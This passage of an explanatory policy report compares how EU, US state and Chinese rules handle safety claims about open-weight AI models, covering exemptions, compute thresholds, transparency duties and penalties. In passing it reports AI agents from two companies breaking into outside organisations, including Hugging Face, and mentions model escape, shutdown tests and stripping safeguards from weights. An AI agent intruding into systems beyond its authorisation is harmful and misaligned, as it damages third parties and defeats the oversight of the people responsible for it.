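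Under the licence condition, developers can lose the exemption if they restrict how people use a model to prevent misuse. According to the Hugging Face guide, standard licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT probably qualify, while licences that restrict use generally don't. It lists Llama 3 8B as a model without the exemption. The Commission does allow specific, proportionate restrictions on uses that could seriously threaten public safety or fundamental rights. A developer that added a use policy to its licence, as Chae and colleagues recommend, would have to keep the policy narrow or do the extra paperwork.

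PPC Land reports that the Commission treats collecting personal data in exchange for access as monetisation, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security and gains nothing commercially. A developer that screens users of a dual-use model through Hugging Face's request form could therefore be monetising the model if it uses the names it collects for any other purpose. Selling licences for commercial use also counts as monetisation.

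Chae and colleagues found that about 61% of the 500 most-downloaded models have permissive licences. This is a rough upper limit on the share that might qualify through such a licence, because some of those models may be too small or specialised for the rules to apply, and others may fail another condition.

The Commission justifies the exemption partly on the ground that open models are already transparent. Anyone can inspect an open model's architecture, so it makes sense not to require a separate description of it. But openness is a poor reason not to require safety results, because the weights don't contain them and someone has to run the tests. Missing safety results matter most for very capable models, so it is sensible that the exemption ends for models with systemic risk, although developers of open models below that threshold still don't have to provide them.

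### Two releases under the rules

OLMo 2 7B has an Apache 2.0 licence and public weights, and its training compute is about a sixtieth of the systemic-risk threshold. The Hugging Face guide classes OLMo 2 as partly exempt. At most, Ai2 has to publish a training-data summary and have a copyright policy, and it might have to do neither if the AI Office accepted that the model was purely for research. The law doesn't require Ai2 to explain what the model's safety score of 80.6 measures.

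Mistral Large 2 is above the threshold, according to the same guide. The French company Mistral released the model's weights in July 2024 under a research licence and required a separate licence for commercial use, so the model would fail the licence and monetisation conditions even if it were below the threshold. Mistral must therefore provide the full technical documentation, including a detailed description of its evaluations and their results, and carry out the testing, risk reduction and incident reporting that Article 55 requires.

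Neither developer has to comply yet, because developers have until 2 August 2027 for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. The same deadline applies to DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4. Newer releases such as Gemma 4, GLM-5.2 and Inkling don't get the extra time if the rules apply to them. If Mistral released a similar model today, it would have to comply immediately, but a person downloading the weights would still have no legal right to see the safety results.

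### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers that don't sign must use other adequate means to show the Commission that they comply.

The transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form that collects the basic information from both annexes. The form marks which items are for the AI Office, which for national authorities and which for downstream companies. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing some of this information but doesn't require it. Developers with an open-source exemption don't need to fill in the form.

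The model report, required by the safety chapter, is much closer to what a reader would need to check a safety claim. It applies only to systemic-risk models, and the developer normally gives it to the AI Office by the time of release. The developer has to explain:

- why it considers the risks acceptable, including the safety margin it allowed
- what could make that reasoning no longer hold
- how it ran and scored the tests, and how it got the model to perform at its best
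- what the results were, with random samples of the model's inputs and outputs
- which safeguards it used and where they might fail
- what independent evaluators found, or why it didn't use any

The model report should give the AI Office most of what Reed and colleagues found missing from public reports on chemical and biological tests. The public gets less, because signatories publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive details.

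The Code also makes some allowance for open weights. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the Code encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to downstream users.

The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, in August 2025, included Mistral, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and none of the large Chinese open-weight developers was on the list. The Code's safety chapter applies only to a company's systemic-risk models, so Google's signature, for example, doesn't by itself mean that the AI Office has a model report for the open model Gemma 4.

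### When someone modifies a model

A person who modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider with legal duties, but the Commission sets a high bar. As a rule of thumb, the modification has to use more than one-third of the computing power that went into training the original:

modification compute > original training compute ÷ 3

A company that fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B for customer service on 100 million tokens would use about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. The limit, one-third of the original training compute, is about 6 × 10²² operations, more than 10,000 times as many. The company would have to train on about 1.3 trillion tokens to reach it.

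Developers often don't publish their training compute. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the compute limits for modifying a model when the original's training compute is unknown. The limit is one-third of 10²⁵ operations if the original has systemic risk, and one-third of 10²³ otherwise. Someone who crosses the limit only has to document the changes and the new training data, not the whole model.

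This rule spares small companies a lot of work, but it depends on how much computing power a modification uses, not on how the modification changes the model's behavior. Removing a model's safeguards, compressing it or merging it with another can all change how often it refuses harmful requests without coming near the one-third limit. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission says it will assess cases individually, so it could treat an unusually dangerous modification differently. For most modified copies on Hugging Face, though, the uploader has no duty under these rules to test whether the original safety claim is still true.

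### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes and fine developers, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can restrict access to a model.

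The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests.

These requests are also the best available sign of how well developers are complying. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes one set on safety and another on copyright and transparency. The second set especially targeted developers that had skipped voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published a training-data summary. Some developers had apparently not published this summary, the one document that even exempt open-source models need. The requests don't show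 how many developers failed to publish it, or whether the others' safety documentation was any good.

The best-known safety requests concern closed models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office questioned both companies after their AI agents broke into outside organisations. The Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. The Commission's digital chief said its requests covered external evaluation, among other subjects. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies for more information in November.

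Uuk also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by researchers and members of the European Parliament. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. With open weights, the AI Office could download a model and rerun a public benchmark without waiting for access, but checking the training compute would still require the developer's records.

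A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This is its strongest remedy, but it is much weaker against open weights because an order to take them off a hub wouldn't reach existing copies. For open models, the threat of a fine or a ban is therefore most useful before release.

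### What the 2026 amendments changed

A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley. It did not change the Article 53 duties or the open-source exemption. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the package postponed many of the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to 2027 and 2028, and gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role.

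Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. This could matter a great deal for open image generators. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies the ban to systems intended for this purpose, and also to systems where such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The safeguards must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the risk, including when users try to get around them without significant technical changes.

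A provider would need test results to demonstrate this, so the ban comes closer than the documentation rules to requiring evidence that safeguards work. The Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't apply to prohibited practices. But the ban covers AI systems, which have components such as a user interface, so it may not cover weights released on their own, which are only a model. The image-editing tools on Hugging Face that generated fake nudes for AI Forensics may qualify as systems. What counts as a reasonable safeguard also depends on how the provider distributes the system, and lawmakers specifically mention open-source releases.

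### Whether smaller developers should have to show evidence

Chae and colleagues argue that laws like the AI Act leave a gap because their safety disclosure rules apply mainly to models above a computing threshold. People who build on smaller open-weight models may never learn how those models behave under attack, or which other models influenced their safety training.

This criticism is largely right, but ending the open-source exemption wouldn't close most of the gap. Many models on a hub are too small or specialised to count as general-purpose, or are light modifications of someone else's model, so their uploaders would have no documentation duties even without the exemption. The exemption mainly affects capable, permissively licensed models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations, whose developers often have the money and staff to run safety tests. Even for those models, the required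 documentation would go to the AI Office and downstream companies, not to the public.

The argument against requiring documentation is that it takes time and that small developers might stop releasing models. EU law limits how much the Commission can require. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, explain that a requirement must be suitable for its purpose, no more restrictive than an equally effective alternative, and not clearly more burdensome than beneficial. They add that regulators lack good methods for deciding when requiring a particular evaluation meets this standard. Requiring every hobbyist to commission a tampering evaluation would almost certainly fail it.

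A much smaller duty could pass. The law could require any company that publishes a safety claim about a general-purpose model to publish the test behind it, including the number of prompts, the grader and the result. A developer that had run the test would have little extra work. The main drawback is that some developers would probably delete the claim instead. Readers would then know less about what those developers had done, but they would see fewer claims that nobody could check.

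## What American and Chinese rules require, and how all the rules compare

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has banned and penalised materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from AI models. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. None of the three laws exempts open-weight models, but they cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most open-weight models were probably trained with far fewer. China sets pass marks for safety tests, but these apply to services offered to the public and probably not to weights that a developer only posts for download.

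### Who SB 53 covers

The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. The count includes any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. A company that has trained or started training such a model is a "frontier developer". It becomes a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

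The law applies when a developer "deploys" a model, which includes making it available for others to use, modify or copy. Publishing weights fits this definition, so an open-weight developer above the threshold has the same duties on release day as a company opening a chatbot to the public.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the developer. None of this is a safety result. A large frontier developer must add summaries of:

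- its assessments of catastrophic risk
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- what else it did to follow its own safety framework

A developer can put all of this in a model card. But the law doesn't require a summary to include specific details, such as the number of prompts, the grader or a score. If the law applied to Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab's one-sentence conclusion about the model without its refusals might satisfy it.

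Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. California could fine a company for releasing a model that its own framework required it to withhold. But the company chooses its own thresholds, so it could avoid a fine by setting vague ones.

### What counts as catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

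The definition leaves out most of what model cards discuss under safety, including bias, hate speech, advice on self-harm and fake nude images. It also leaves out much of the hacking that CAISI tested, because it covers cyberattacks only when the model acts largely on its own. GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop an exploit, but if a person used that help to attack a company, the attack would fall outside the definition because the person would be supervising it.

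The definition also limits the marginal-risk argument. It excludes information that people can already get in much the same form, but only from "a source other than a foundation model". A textbook would count as such a source, but the rival models that OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab pointed to would not. In California, a covered developer that relied on rival models could still argue that its own model would not "materially contribute" to a disaster.

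### What the ban could mean for an unsupported claim

The ban covers statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models, or about how the developer manages that risk. It exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The table gives invented examples for a large frontier developer.

| Statement about Model B | Evidence behind it | Would the ban apply? |
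|---|---|---|
| "Produces less hate speech than Model A" | None | No, because this isn't a catastrophic risk |
| "Gives no expert-level help with biological weapons" | Tests found that it does | Probably |
| The same statement | Sound tests that missed the problem | Probably not |
| The same statement | No tests | Unclear |

The last row matters most here. The law doesn't require a developer to have evidence before making a claim, and an unsupported claim can be true, so the state would have to show that the statement was materially false or misleading. But the exception requires reasonableness as well as good faith, and a developer that had never tested its model would struggle to explain why its confidence was reasonable. A claim could also mislead by implying a test that nobody had run, though courts would have to decide how far that argument goes.

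A case could be hard to prove because outsiders can't see a company's unpublished results. SB 53 helps by protecting employees who work on these risks if they report violations to the state's Attorney General. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to it. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. The law also bans false statements by smaller frontier developers, but only large ones face the civil penalty.

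### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's definitions, including the 10²⁶ threshold and the revenue test, as well as its ban on misleading statements. It requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each part of its framework, whereas California requires only a description. The act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

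Illinois adds an audit requirement. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

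| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Exemption for open weights | None | None | None |

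New York does exempt academic research by its own accredited universities, whether or not they publish the weights.

The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer followed the law, not whether the model is safe, and could approve a developer that ran a weak test and described it accurately. But the ban on misleading statements is in the same section of the law as the duties the auditor must check, so an auditor would have reason to compare a developer's public claims about catastrophic risk with its internal results. No other rule covered here requires an outsider to do that every year. Illinois also requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, specifically to help people verify claims about models.

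Finding good auditors may be hard. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety and that AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence from the companies.

The laws apply equally to open and closed models, but some of these duties suit open weights poorly. A developer must report critical safety incidents, such as a catastrophe caused by its model, but it usually can't see what people do with downloaded copies. The security rules protect unreleased weights. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model becomes a frontier developer only if their own training uses enough computing power to meet the threshold. The original developer must publish a new report only for its own substantial modifications, and its framework explains what it considers substantial.

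### Why capable open models can fall below the threshold

Even leading closed models can be trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models it had released that year were below this threshold, including some that were the most capable at the time. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the company as adding that many used "considerably less". Anthropic included training after the initial stage, so its figure covers roughly the same training that counts under the state laws.

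The laws may still cover Anthropic. A reply to backslashN points out that the statement is consistent with the company's largest models exceeding the 10²⁶ threshold, and one such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But the laws require release reports only for models above the threshold, so a covered company can release a capable model below it without publishing a risk summary.

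Open-weight models are even more likely to fall below the threshold. The following totals estimate their training compute from developers' published figures, using the same rough formula as before (6 × parameters × tokens).

| Open-weight model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3% |
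| DeepSeek-V3, the base for R1 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the formula leaves out reinforcement learning. Newer models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro may have used several times as much computing power as their predecessors, but reaching the threshold would take about 30 times as much.

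Google, Meta and OpenAI are the open-weight developers most likely to be covered, because they have the revenue and train very large models, but their open releases may not be. The estimate for gpt-oss-120b was about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so OpenAI probably wouldn't have had to publish its worst-case study under SB 53 had the law been in force. The law's ban on misleading statements concerns frontier models, so it probably wouldn't cover claims about gpt-oss either. Meta's planned release of Muse Spark 1.2's weights could be the first important test, depending on how much computing power Meta used to train the model.

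DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are probably not covered, judging by the models in the table, and Ai2 almost certainly isn't. It's unclear whether Z.ai is covered without a training total for GLM-5.3. A start-up such as Reflection AI, which MacCarthy names among US open-weight developers, would have only the lighter duties while its revenue stayed below $500 million, even if it trained a model above the threshold.

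### Whether a lower threshold would help

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOPs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argues that recent gains have come largely from better algorithms and that a test based only on 10²⁶ can miss capable models. He cites the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents as an incident that the threshold kept outside regulation. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

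David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a 10²⁵ threshold would burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he also put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed level. Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison, since most of its 2026 models used less than a tenth of Sacks's figure. Keeping the revenue test would also spare small companies most of the cost.

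The stronger objection is that 10²⁵ is still too high to cover many open-weight models. Of the three in the table, it would cover only Llama 3.1 405B, the oldest. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 each used about a third of the threshold amount. Lowering the threshold again, to 10²⁴, would cover both, but also many models that pose no catastrophic risk. A developer can also save computing power by training on a stronger model's outputs, and the state laws don't mention the computing power used to train the stronger model.

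A threshold based on tested capability would measure danger better than one based on computing power. But nobody knows the test results until the developer has trained the model, whereas a company can estimate in advance how much computing power training will take and prepare. A law could use both measures, as the EU's does, but SB 53 doesn't let California's officials designate a dangerous model that falls below the computing threshold.

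California could change its definitions. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any updates by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, taking into account views from the open-source community. The department must also consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Only the Legislature can adopt the recommendations. Lawmakers acknowledged in the text of SB 53 that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

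### What China tests before a service launches

China regulates the services people use, whatever the size of the model behind them. Its main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, have been in force since August 2023. *Beyond the Binary* notes that they apply to both open and closed models and mostly concern content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less focus on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour.

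If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this covers public chatbots, and regulators expect providers to finish before launch. A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, explains how to run the assessment. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values", which ranges from undermining state power to promoting terrorism, violence and obscenity
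- discrimination
- commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- violations of individual rights, such as privacy and reputation
- inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine

Chemical and biological weapons, autonomous hacking and loss of control are not among the 31. A model could therefore pass a Chinese assessment without being examined for any of the risks that SB 53 covers.

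TC260-003 does set numerical pass marks, which the EU and US state laws don't. At least 90% of a service's sampled answers must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. But providers compile their own questions, so two services that each refuse 95% may not be equally strict. The scores go to regulators, and people choosing a model don't normally see them. (A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.)

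The Interim Measures don't apply to organisations that develop generative AI without offering a service to the public in mainland China. They therefore probably don't require a developer that only posts weights for download to test them. If another company puts those weights behind a public app in China, that company is the provider and has to do the assessment. This fits the description in *Beyond the Binary*, because a service gets no exemption for running on an open model.

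Like many Chinese developers, DeepSeek both publishes weights and offers a chatbot, which it has to assess. The result may be of little use to someone who downloads the weights, since a provider can use filters to pass, and Concordia AI's shutdown tests suggest that a model can behave much worse without filters.

### How the rules compare

The table uses Hugging Face as the example of a hub. Unless otherwise noted, the EU column covers models with systemic risk, the US column covers large frontier developers, and the Chinese column covers services offered to the public.

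| | Hub norms | Voluntary frameworks | EU | US states | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety results required | No | Depends on the company | Yes, for the AI Office | Yes, as a public summary | Yes, for regulators |
| Test method disclosed | Optional | Often only in part | Yes, to the AI Office | General approach only | Yes, to regulators |
| Tampering evaluation | No | Rare | Adversarial tests, but not specifically on altered weights | No | No |
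| Outside tester | No | Depends on the company | The voluntary code asks for one or a reason for having none | Must disclose any role; Illinois audits compliance from 2028 | Optional |
| Update after modification | Recommended | Depends on the company | Others have duties only after very large modifications | Developer's own substantial changes only | New assessment after major updates |
| Penalty for a false claim | None specific | None | Fine for misleading the AI Office; none specific to model cards | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in two states; catastrophic risk only | None specific to published weights |

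The rules differ most in who can see the evidence. The EU can demand the most detail, including test methods and sample answers, but people who download the model have no right to see it. The US states require much less detail but make developers publish it. To check a safety claim, someone would need both the detail and the right to read it, and none of these laws provides both.

The rules also cover different harms. Hate speech and discrimination are central to China's tests but fall outside the US states' definition of catastrophic risk. The state laws focus mainly on dangers such as help with biological weapons, which China's list does not include. A developer in either place could truthfully write that its model "meets legal safety requirements," and readers could easily misunderstand which harms it had tested for. EU law is broader than the US state laws, but its testing duties apply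 only to the most advanced models.

The US state laws go furthest on false claims because they penalize companies for false statements to the public. But their scope is narrow, and a claim about a popular open-weight model is likely to fall outside the ban, either because the developer trained the model with too little computing power or because the claim concerns an everyday harm.

Suppose a Chinese company trains Model B with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, publishes the weights under an MIT licence, and writes in the model card that Model B is "safer than Model A". Hugging Face doesn't ask for a test. The EU's open-source exemption probably removes the duty to document a test, the US state laws don't cover models trained with that little compute, and the Chinese rules apply only if someone offers Model B to the public in China as a service. The company could make this claim without testing either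 model, and none of these AI rules would require it to produce evidence.
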